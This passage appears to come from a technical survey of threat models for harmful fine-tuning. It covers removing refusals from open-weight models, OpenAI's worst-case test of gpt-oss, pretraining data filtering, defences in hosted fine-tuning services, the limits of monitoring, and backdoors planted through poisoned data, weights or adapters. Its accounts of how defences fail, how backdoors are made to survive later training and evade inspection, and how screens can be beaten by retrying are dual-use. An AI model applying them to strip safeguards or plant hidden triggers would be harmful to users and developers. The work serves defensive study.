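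The researchers also tested adaptive attackers who changed the training settings, moderately changed the harmful requests, or tried to raise the model's entropy again, and report that the defence remained effective. For an attacker who starts with supervised training, they combine TokenBuncher with SEAM, the defence that sets harmful and ordinary learning against each other. These are better tests than most defences receive. But the 52.4% is an average over algorithms, and an attacker who can try all four will keep the one that works best. The limit on the training signal also depends on the model's current entropy, so it offers little protection once another kind of training has restored that entropy.

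### Attackers who do not fine-tune

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that TAR and SEAM, two defences built against fine-tuning, also failed against people who held the weights but did not fine-tune. They directly measured how success grows with the number of attempts. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which at least one randomly chosen attempt worked against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with SEAM. The last column applies the formula for independent attempts to the measured 4%.

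| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 16% | 18% |
| 10 | 26% | 34% |
| 20 | 39% | 56% |
| 96 | 73% | 98% |

The measured rate grows more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because most of the settings fail on some requests. It still rises from 4% to 73%, so testing this defence with one random attempt would have been very misleading. Choosing the attempt well helped even more. When Kuo and colleagues first compared the settings on a separate set of requests, the best single one succeeded on 58%, a higher rate than 20 random attempts had achieved. That comparison also uses up attempts, but the attacker needs to make it only once and can reuse the result on every later request.

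Kuo and colleagues propose an extra defence, ART, which includes one of these attacks in the model's safety training. Developers can add it to existing defences, and it lowered the attacks' success rates by 10% to 20%. This improvement is modest, because even if the success rate fell 20 percentage points from 73%, the attacker would still succeed on more than half of the requests.

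## A developer who tests the worst case before releasing weights

*TamperBench* reports harmful answers from all 21 open-weight models it attacked, so a developer about to release weights should expect somebody to remove the model's refusals. The developer can still find out how much the model would help an attacker without those refusals, and can decide not to release it.

OpenAI tested the worst case before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with the "High" capability level in its policy on severe risks. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

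| Field | Worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | To get the most capable help possible with biological threats or cyberattacks; needs no stealth and no trigger |
| Attacker's access | Full weights, plus a web browser and a computer terminal for the model to use |
| Attacker's knowledge | Expert in machine learning; able to collect specialist data |
| Attacker's budget (added) | Computing time worth a seven-figure sum in dollars, but too little to build a comparable model from scratch |
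| Defender's goal | To learn before release how dangerous the model could become |
| Defender's control | Pre-training data, safety training and the decision to release; none afterwards |
| Defender's access | Full weights |
| Defender's auxiliary resources | OpenAI's own training software, specialist datasets, other models for comparison and outside reviewers |
| Limit on cost to ordinary users (added) | None stated |
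| Order of moves (added) | The developer simulates the attack, then decides; real attackers act after release, with whatever data and tools exist by then |
| Threshold for success (added) | The model stays below High, for which OpenAI has published no scores, and does not significantly advance what open-weight models can do |

### Playing the attacker

The simulated attacker is much stronger than those in most academic tests. The team used the reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models and assumed the attacker had similar tools. Like Rosati and colleagues, they excluded anyone able to train a comparable model from scratch.

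That boundary depends on more than computing power. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At an assumed two dollars an hour, this would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The excluded attacker must therefore also be short of expertise, data or money for failed attempts.

The first kind of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on a test of advanced science. The second kind aimed to make the model more capable in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, some of which a novice probably could not have assembled. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system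 to find a hidden piece of text.

### What the retrained model could do

The assessment relied mainly on four biology tests. The table compares the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
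| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

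The fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline on the long answers, where the released version had scored zero because it refused to answer. It remained below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after extra training for that task. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned versions performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

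Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Most failures came from poor planning and clumsy tool use, which training on security exercises didn't fix.

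An attacker can also retry. Wallace and colleagues adapted the formula for repeated attempts to allow for attempts that tend to fail together:

share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt. When α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. They fitted this curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded code for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts, but repeated failures on a live system would risk detection.

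OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. The company released the weights, and the researchers say their findings contributed to the decision. They also say a real attacker might do better, because the tests used small datasets and simple tools and did not include further pre-training on the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out.

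### How much harm the release adds

OpenAI gave particular weight to added harm, meaning how much more an attacker could do with the new model than with what was already available. A dangerous model may add little harm if people can already download an equally dangerous one, so added harm depends on which other models are available at the time.

According to the model card, OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the assessment, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. If OpenAI had decided whether to release the weights a few weeks earlier, they would have seemed to add more to what open models could already do.

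The strength of the evidence also depends on the comparison model. In biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most that an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. The public could not freely use that version, so scoring below it is weaker evidence of low added harm than scoring level with Kimi K2, which anyone could download.

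The developer also fine-tuned only its own model, which probably made the added harm look larger than it was. Suppose a new model scores 60 after malicious fine-tuning and its best rival scores 57 as released, a gap of 3 points. If the same training would lift the rival to 61, the new model adds no harm on this test.

Added harm can't be the only criterion, however, because small additions can accumulate. Suppose a score of 60 counts as High and the best open-weight model scores 50. Five developers could each release a model 2 points better than the last, and each could truthfully report a small addition, but the fifth model would reach High. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

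*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also supports comparing a model with existing ones, but stresses that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm may follow. A developer can repeat the comparison later, but the result can only inform the next release.

### The attackers in tests from 2026

Several outside tests in 2026 assumed attackers with far fewer resources. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested 14 language models on long tasks that imitate the steps of real crimes. According to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026), the institute found that the models gave little practical help with fraud, though "uncensored" open-weight models posed more risk than closed models with safeguards. The test assumed a criminal who downloads an uncensored model instead of retraining one. A pilot study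 of terrorist misuse, published by the Combating Terrorism Center, found almost no safeguards left on models that others had uncensored.

SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or sensitive biology tasks and was only a few months behind leading closed models in both fields. The attacker in this test could use the model as released. GLM-5.2 also raises the baseline against which added harm is measured, so a developer assessing gpt-oss for the first time today would probably find that it added less harm than it did in August 2025.

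These tests show what people with little expertise can get from available models, while OpenAI tested how much more an expert could get from one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of open weights has to include malicious fine-tuning. It adds that researchers still don't know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

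If a test shows that the model is too dangerous to release, the developer can withhold it or train another model without the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had never learned such material would resist fine-tuning better than one whose developer had tried to suppress it afterwards.

Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a list that a language model drew up from 24,453 scientific texts related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. About 92% of the pre-training documents passed this way.
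2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges hazardous.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. The researchers could also skip the classifier and discard every document the word list caught. This "strong" filter removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage of training. The "weak" filter worked the same way in pre-training but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

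They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-bio, the multiple-choice test that several of the earlier studies used. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so they used two stricter versions. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the other scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives.

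The attack trained each model on 305 million tokens of biology text related to the test, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training better than unfiltered models with circuit breaking, a defence added after pre-training that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering improved on such defences by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. This supports their explanation that later defences often hide knowledge without removing it.

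Ten thousand steps is still a small budget. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which costs $136 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour. OpenAI's simulated attacker could spend at least $1 million. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could cheaply train for longer, but they expect good data to be scarcer, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. How much data an attacker would need to restore genuinely dangerous knowledge is unknown.

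Ordinary users seem to lose little outside biology. The researchers found no loss of unrelated ability in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But standard tests may miss some effects, and the strong filter discards about one pre-training document in twelve, including some that mention the listed terms for harmless reasons. The models were also small and had no chat training, so the experiment doesn't establish how much users of a model like gpt-oss would lose.

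OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It had filtered hazardous material from the pre-training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. They expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology, but it did about as well. The comparison involves two different models and a milder reduction than in *Deep Ignorance*, so it does not contradict that paper, but it suggests that modest filtering may achieve little.

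Filtering also fails when the attacker supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the information. This weakness is relevant to OpenAI's test, in which the attacker's model could search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search without the model, which limits how much the model adds. Their reply is persuasive when the search finds a plain answer, but less so when the user needs help to interpret or combine the results.

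Filtering also does not seem to work for every kind of harm. Models trained without toxic text have not consistently resisted harmful fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. If so, filtering would do little against an attacker who wants persuasive abuse.

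### Who checks the developer

OpenAI designed the attack, ran it, interpreted the scores and decided whether to release its own model. A developer that wants to release benefits from a low score, and can get one by giving the simulated attacker too little data, time or skill. Even an honest team may overlook a method that somebody else will find.

Using the company's best training tools is a partial answer, since few outsiders could have mounted as strong an attack. OpenAI also asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 and judged six of its own to be urgent. In its view, OpenAI carried out five of those six and partly addressed the other. The changes included correcting a protocol test that had overstated performance and training the model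 on data closer to that test, which made the simulated attacker stronger.

The review was limited, however. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. The scope included only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise, or what would happen if a better-resourced group retrained the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that improves the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could then benefit from an investment far beyond their own budget.

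OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to set out clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check whether the model scored below o3, but not whether it stayed below those thresholds.

Publishing the method lets others criticize its assumptions, but OpenAI gave only general details and withheld the fine-tuned weights to avoid helping attackers. Now that gpt-oss is public, independent researchers can run stronger attacks. If they show that OpenAI underestimated the risk, OpenAI can change how it tests its next model, but it can't recall the gpt-oss weights.

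## A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service

In a hosted fine-tuning service, the provider keeps the weights, so an attacker can change the model only through the data they upload. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) state in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* that their attacker cannot alter the architecture, the loss or the way the provider minimises it. The template below combines their threat model with assumptions from other studies of hosted services.

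| Field | Hosted service |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | To get harmful answers from the model, or to make the provider liable for them; many customers who weaken a model have no such goal |
| Attacker's access | Uploads training data and uses the finished model; cannot read or change the weights |
| Attacker's knowledge | Varies between studies; a fair test reveals the kind of defence but not its secrets |
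| Attacker's budget (added) | No stated limit; the tests used 100 harmful examples alone, or larger datasets that were mostly harmless |
| Defender's goal | To keep the model refusing harmful requests after training, while it learns the customer's task |
| Defender's control | Before, during and after tuning, including every later request |
| Defender's access | Full weights and the customer's data |
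| Defender's auxiliary resources | Harmful requests with safe answers and with harmful answers, none of them from the attack |
| Limit on cost to ordinary users (added) | None stated; the tests report accuracy on the customer's task |
| Order of moves (added) | The provider prepares the model, the customer uploads data, and the provider can respond before, during and after training |
| Threshold for success (added) | None stated; the tests report a harmful score or an attack success rate |

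The order of moves favours the provider, which, unlike a developer who releases weights, sees the data before training on it and can change the defence between jobs. Most studies leave out part of this advantage. For example, *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that nobody can separate the harmful examples in an upload from the harmless ones. Tests on such data, like the tests of frozen safety layers, represent a service whose screening has already failed.

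### What the provider can do at each stage

In their survey of harmful fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues assume that the provider fully controls safety training, fine-tuning and deployment. The provider can then act at six points:

| Point | What the provider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before any customer arrives | Train the model to resist later changes | Vaccine |
| When data arrives | Reject suspicious examples or reduce their influence | SEAL |
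| When setting up the job | Limit the learning rate, the amount of data or the number of passes | A cap on passes |
| During training | Change the training procedure | Lisa, SaLoRA |
| Before the model goes into service | Test the model and repair it | Safe LoRA |
| While the customer uses it | Add text to prompts, check answers and close accounts | BackdoorAlign |

SEAL learns to rank a customer's examples by how well they fit with safe behaviour, then gives the safest ones more influence on training. According to Li and colleagues, its success depends on the safety examples it learns the ranking from, so it may miss kinds of harm that those examples don't cover. In tests, training on data with no harmful content has sharply reduced models' refusals, so screening content is not enough on its own.

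Limits on training settings apply whatever the data contains, but they can make the service less useful. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on mathematics problems with 20% harmful examples mixed in. Larger datasets made the model both more accurate at mathematics and more harmful. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with more passes through the data. A provider that caps dataset size or the number of passes will therefore leave some legitimate customers with less accurate models.

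After training, the provider can put harmful requests to the model and repair it if it answers too many. Huang and colleagues explain that repeating the original safety training for every job would take too much computation and might undo the customisation. Safe LoRA requires no further training or data. It compares a base model with its safety-trained version to find the direction in which safety training moved the weights in each layer. Where the customer's adapter departs too far from that direction, Safe LoRA removes the part of the adapter's change that doesn't follow it. Because it treats each layer as a whole, it may also remove something that the customer's task needs. Removing a backdoor is a separate problem from repairing a model that answers harmful requests.

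### OpenAI's service is closing

Researchers often use OpenAI's fine-tuning service as their example, but OpenAI is closing it. An email from the company, which a customer posted under the title *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, says it is winding down the platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to do so on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers will lose it on 6 January 2027.

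One customer wrote in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that supervised fine-tuning was already limited to versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning to o4-mini.

Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base model. Several older fine-tuned models, including versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, will stop running on 23 October 2026.

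These changes narrow OpenAI's threat model. An attacker now needs an established account and cannot replace it with a new one if OpenAI closes it. After January there will be no new uploads to screen, but a model made unsafe before then could stay in use. OpenAI will therefore still need to test models and watch how customers use them.

Recent papers also name Mistral, Google and Anthropic as providers of fine-tuning, but their services may have changed since those papers were written. Anyone applying the template to a particular service would have to fill in several rows from its current terms.

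### Malicious, unlucky and unaffected customers

A malicious customer may want the model's help with something harmful. Because the customer could also download an open-weight model, which nobody would monitor, the hosted service is attractive mainly if its model is more capable. Huang and colleagues describe another customer who wants to frame the provider, a motive that does not arise with released weights. This customer trains the model on harmful data, prompts it for harmful answers, and blames the provider because the answers came from its servers. Either attack can be cheap. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, were enough to compromise GPT-3.5.

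Other customers weaken the model's safety by accident. Some fail to notice harmful examples in their data, which Huang and colleagues think is more common than a deliberate attack. Others do it with data that contains nothing harmful. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on school mathematics problems and, separately, on questions paired with database queries. The table shows the share of malicious requests that each model answered harmfully before training and after 20 passes through the data.

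| Model | Before | After mathematics | After database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.5% | 14.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.6% | 42.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 12.1% | 31.6% | 52.8% |

The amount of training may explain much of why code appeared more dangerous than mathematics. The code dataset held more than 60,000 pairs and the mathematics dataset about 7,500 problems. If the researchers used both in full, five passes through the code covered over 300,000 examples, about twice as many as 20 passes through the mathematics.

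Zhang and colleagues explain the accidental damage by comparing gradients. The gradients that preserve safety lie in a small number of directions, while those that improve the customer's task spread over many more. The two sets often partly oppose each other, so a training step that makes the model better at the task can also move it slightly away from safe behaviour, and these effects add up over a long run.

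Ordinary data does not always have this effect. Li and colleagues trained a standard LoRA adapter for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with one pass over 5,000 general instructions, and the model's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 82% to 95%. This doesn't contradict the results in the table, because the run was far shorter and used different data. The increase may not be an improvement, because the test looked for phrases such as "I cannot" in answers to harmful requests, and the results do not include refusals of harmless ones. A model that had become more likely to refuse any request would have scored just as well.

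A third kind of customer uploads harmless data that would leave the model safe even without a defence. A provider that cannot identify these customers in advance has to apply its defences to them too. Lisa adds computation to each of their training jobs. SaLoRA doubles the storage that an adapter needs, although an adapter is still small compared with the whole model. In its developers' tests, BackdoorAlign added 150 tokens to every prompt. None of these overheads is large by itself, but these customers get no benefit from them for their own models.

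### Lisa

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, begin with a simple remedy for forgetting. The provider trains for some steps on safety examples, then for some steps on the customer's data, and repeats the cycle. How well this works depends on how the provider divides the steps. The researchers tried several divisions on Llama 2 7B with 10% harmful examples in the customer's data:

| Safety steps in each cycle of 1,000 | Harmful answers |
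|---|---|
| 0 | 51.6% |
| 100 | 48.4% |
| 500 | 46.0% |
| 900 | 37.3% |
| 1,000 | 34.0% |

The model in the last row was never trained on the customer's data, yet a third of its answers were still harmful. Much of the harmfulness in this experiment therefore did not come from the customer's data.

Spending 900 steps in every 1,000 on safety would make fine-tuning very slow. With fewer safety steps, the researchers found, the weights drifted too far during each turn, so that training on one dataset undid the work of training on the other. Lisa adds a penalty for this drift:

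- Safety turn: minimise L_safe(θ) + (μ/2) · ‖θ − θ_task‖²
- Customer's turn: minimise L_task(θ) + (μ/2) · ‖θ − θ_safe‖²

L_task is the loss on the customer's data. θ_task is the weights at the end of the latest turn on the customer's data, θ_safe is the weights at the end of the latest turn on the safety data, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. If μ is zero, the method is simple alternation, and if μ is very large, the model hardly learns anything in either turn. In the original tests, the penalty lowered the harmful score by up to 6.54 percentage points compared with simple alternation, and accuracy on the customer's task fell by at most 0.43 points.

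Li and colleagues tested Lisa on smaller and newer models. They mixed 200 harmful examples into 2,000 training examples and trained for 20 passes. Lisa reduced the harmful score of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct from 89.0% to 78.5%, and that of Qwen3 4B Instruct from 90.0% to 77.5%. Both scores are still too high for a provider to reasonably deploy either model.

Li and colleagues also conclude that Lisa left the customer's task largely unaffected, but their experiment can't show whether Lisa interferes with learning the task, because the models had apparently not learned it. They cite Llama's accuracy, which was 53.0% without the defence and 55.4% with it. Guessing would score about 50%, since the task was to label sentences as positive or negative. Three different models trained without Lisa all scored exactly 53.0%, perhaps because each gave nearly every sentence the same label.

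Other tests found Lisa much more effective. Liu and colleagues, who worked with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, report a harmful score of 14.8% with Lisa when 10% of the data was harmful, rising to 20.1% at 40%. The length of training may account for part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues varied it directly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answered 1.5% of malicious requests harmfully before any fine-tuning:

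| Training method | 100 harmful examples, 5 passes | 100 harmful examples, 20 passes | Database queries, 5 passes | Database queries, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 100% | 28.5% | 45.0% |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 55.8% | 14.8% | 32.4% |
| BackdoorAlign | 10.0% | 46.3% | 12.6% | 28.9% |

Lisa prevented most of the damage from five passes over purely harmful data, but after 20 passes the model answered more than half of the malicious requests. The provider can therefore make Lisa much more effective by also limiting the number of passes, a limit that the holder of released weights would ignore. The limit disadvantages customers whose tasks need longer training.

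Zhang and colleagues also found that no single weighting of safety data against customer data suited every task. A weighting that worked for code could fail for mathematics, so a provider would have to tune it for each kind of job or accept that it would be wrong for some customers.

### SaLoRA and BackdoorAlign

SaLoRA changes the adapter and leaves the training schedule alone. As Li and colleagues describe it, the provider uses a small set of harmful requests and safe answers to locate the features on which the model's safe behaviour depends. From these it computes a fixed module that keeps the customer's adapter at right angles to them. In the simplest case there is one safety direction, s, of length 1, and the provider replaces an update u with

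u − (u · s) s

If u = (3, −1) and s = (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The update keeps its movement along the first axis, which doesn't affect safety, and loses its movement along the second. Zhang and colleagues use similar arithmetic in their own defence, SPF, but apply it to the gradient at each step and remove only the parts that conflict with safety. They report that SPF preserves nearly all of a model's original safety, even after fine-tuning on harmful data.

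SaLoRA gave much less protection in the tests by Li and colleagues. When 5% of the 5,000 training examples were harmful, it reduced attack success from 96% to 84% on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and from 94% to 88% on Qwen3 4B Instruct. Each figure comes from 100 requests, so the difference on Qwen is six answers and could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues suggest that SaLoRA is better suited to preventing accidental damage. After fine-tuning on the harmless instructions, Llama refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with an ordinary adapter. But even the ordinary adapter raised refusals above their original level, so there was no accidental damage to prevent. A better test would use the long runs on code or mathematics in which Zhang and colleagues saw safety decline.

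BackdoorAlign, the defence with the secret string, needs the provider's help during training and on every later prompt. In the table above, it did slightly better than Lisa in all four columns but, like Lisa, weakened as training continued.

### What remains without the provider's control

Antibody combines two defences, one of which the provider builds into the weights before any customer arrives. Nguyen and colleagues want harmful examples to have little effect on the model, so they look for weights around which the harmful loss is nearly flat. They measure its sharpness as

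S(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min over ‖φ − θ‖ ≤ ρ of L_harm(φ)

Here φ stands for any set of weights within a distance ρ of θ. If the harmful loss is 3.0 at θ and no lower than 2.9 anywhere within that distance, the sharpness is only 0.1, and a short stretch of harmful training can achieve little. At each step of safety training, the provider moves the weights against the direction

∇L_safe + λ · ∇S, where λ = max(0, (a − ∇S · ∇L_safe) ÷ ‖∇S‖²)

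The number a sets how much each step must flatten the loss. When ordinary safety training already flattens it enough, λ is zero and the provider changes nothing. Otherwise λ is just large enough to make up the shortfall. If λ were constant, the method would be the same as Booster.

The provider applies the other defence while training on the customer's data. An ordinary training step averages the gradients of all the examples in a batch, so a few harmful ones can strongly affect the result. Antibody uses what the model learned in safety training to give less weight to examples that look harmful and more to those that look harmless. Nguyen and colleagues present the two defences as complementary: the first makes the model slower to become harmful, and the second lets it learn from harmless examples while limiting what it learns from harmful ones.

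An attacker who steals the weights also chooses the training code, and would choose ordinary training, without the weighting of examples. That leaves only the flat region, which is a property of the weights themselves, and it may not remain effective for long. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that defences fixed before fine-tuning may fail against long training or a high learning rate. Booster, which flattens the harmful loss in nearly the same way, made almost no difference to the final harmfulness of Llama 3.1 in the longer attacks by Zloczower and colleagues. Results for the whole of Antibody are therefore weak evidence of how a stolen or released copy would hold up.

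### When most alarms are false

A provider that screens uploads has to decide what to do when the screen flags a job. Suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs, 10 of them malicious, and the screen detects 95% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Jobs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9.5 |
| Not malicious | 9,990 | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109.4 |

Only 9.5 of the 109.4 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. A provider that closed every flagged account would shut out about ten innocent customers for each attacker it stopped. The screen is still useful because it reduces 10,000 jobs to about 109, few enough for people to review.

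A second check would help if it made different mistakes. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would confirm about 9 of the malicious jobs and only 1 of the others, so about 90% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two checks that read the data are unlikely to be independent, since the same medical or legal text may trigger both. A test of the trained model is more likely to make different mistakes. It can also catch accidental damage, which a search for malicious data would miss.

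If each malicious upload has an independent 5% chance of passing the screen, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Closing an account after a confirmed detection therefore protects the service only if the attacker can't easily open another.

Once the model is in use, a provider that monitors its answers can have many chances to detect an attacker. If a monitor catches only 20% of harmful answers and its errors are independent, a customer who obtains ten harmful answers has about an 89% chance of triggering at least one alarm. But honest customers also make many requests. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, a customer with 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The provider would do better to look for repeated alarms from the same customer than to act on the first.

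Instead of closing flagged accounts, a provider could use the screen to decide which jobs get a computationally heavy defence such as Lisa. About 99% of honest customers in the invented example would then avoid the extra computation, and a false alarm would mean only a slower job and perhaps a slightly less accurate model. However, the defence would not cover the malicious jobs that the screen missed, or most of the customers whose ordinary data weakens the model by accident.

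## A third party who supplies poisoned data, weights or adapters

The provider of a hosted fine-tuning service can monitor both the training and the finished model. A developer who fine-tunes on their own machines has no provider to do this, and may start from a dataset, model or adapter that a third party has poisoned. In that case the developer is the victim of the attack and often the only defender against it.

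A third party can easily supply poisoned components. Li and colleagues note that organisations gather instruction data from crowd workers and open communities, where vetting is difficult, and that people download adapters from Hugging Face that no institution has reviewed. The template below separates suppliers of data, base weights and adapters because the victim can inspect different things in each case.

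| Field | Supplier of data | Supplier of base weights | Supplier of adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A backdoor that stays hidden until its trigger appears and survives later training | The same, or to find out what private data the victim trained on | A hidden backdoor in an adapter that does its advertised job well |
| Attacker's access | Some of the training examples | Full weights before release | Their own adapter, and public adapters to merge it with |
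| Attacker's knowledge | The kind of task, but not the training settings | Often neither the victim's data nor the settings | The base model, but not the victim's data |
| Attacker's budget (added) | 1% to 50% of the examples in the tests | About 15 examples for a direct edit | 400 examples for one backdoor, reusable in many adapters |
| Defender's goal | To find or remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger | The same | The same |
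| Defender's control | Before, during and after tuning | From the choice of model onwards | Before and after merging |
| Defender's access | The data and full weights | Full weights, or text only if the supplier hosts the model | The adapter and the base model's weights |
| Defender's auxiliary resources | Harmful requests with safe or harmful answers | The same, and perhaps official weights to compare | The same, and official base and instruct weights |
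| Limit on cost to ordinary users (added) | None stated; the tests report task performance | None stated | None stated |
| Order of moves (added) | The supplier commits first; the victim inspects the data without knowing the trigger | The supplier commits first; the victim may train the model further | The supplier commits first; the victim merges or loads the adapter |
| Threshold for success (added) | None stated; most tests report success with and without the trigger | None stated | None stated; the tests report refusals and task accuracy |

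### Why the backdoor has to hide and last

Unlike someone who retrains a model for private use, a supplier has to get the backdoor past the victim's tests. The poisoned data, weights or adapter also has to be useful, or nobody will adopt it. In one case Li and colleagues describe, poisoning the data used to train software agents made the agents better at their tasks, and safety tools classed every poisoned sample as harmless. A victim could easily have mistaken the improvement for a sign of good data.

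The supplier needs a backdoor to persist because the victim continues training after the supplier has given up control. Li and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues found that backdoors with short triggers nearly stopped working after one round of renewed safety training, while those triggered by whole sentences survived several rounds. But a long, odd sentence is easier to notice in a dataset or a user's prompt, so the attacker gives up some stealth for persistence.

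Some suppliers avoid this problem by making the victim's own changes to the model activate the backdoor. In an attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning activates it. In an attack by Egashira and colleagues, the released model behaves normally, and it behaves maliciously only after the user compresses it to run on a smaller machine. A victim who tests the model before compressing it will find nothing wrong.

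Stealth also depends on who provides the trigger. If the trigger is a rare phrase, the attacker must be able to send it to the finished application. If it is a topic, ordinary users will raise it without knowing that it is a trigger, and the attacker never needs to contact the model again.

Poisoned weights can threaten privacy too. Li and colleagues describe an attack by Wen and colleagues in which a supplier alters a model before the victim fine-tunes it. Queries to the fine-tuned model then reveal whether a particular record was in the victim's private data. The model's answers may be safe, so a search for harmful behaviour would miss this attack.

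### Results on small models

Li and colleagues reran several published attacks on the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, and some of them also on the instruction-trained versions of the two larger models. These are the results for poisoned instruction data:

| Trigger | Intended effect | Share of data poisoned | Success with the trigger | Same behaviour without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
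| A programming language as the topic | Inserting a harmless line of code | 1% | 64.5% to 71.5% | 1.0% to 1.5% |
| A politician as the topic | Negative opinions of the politician | 1% | 0%; 69.5% to 71.5% of answers were positive | 0% to 0.5% positive |
| None | Mentioning a brand | 10% | Not applicable | 4.0% to 7.4% |
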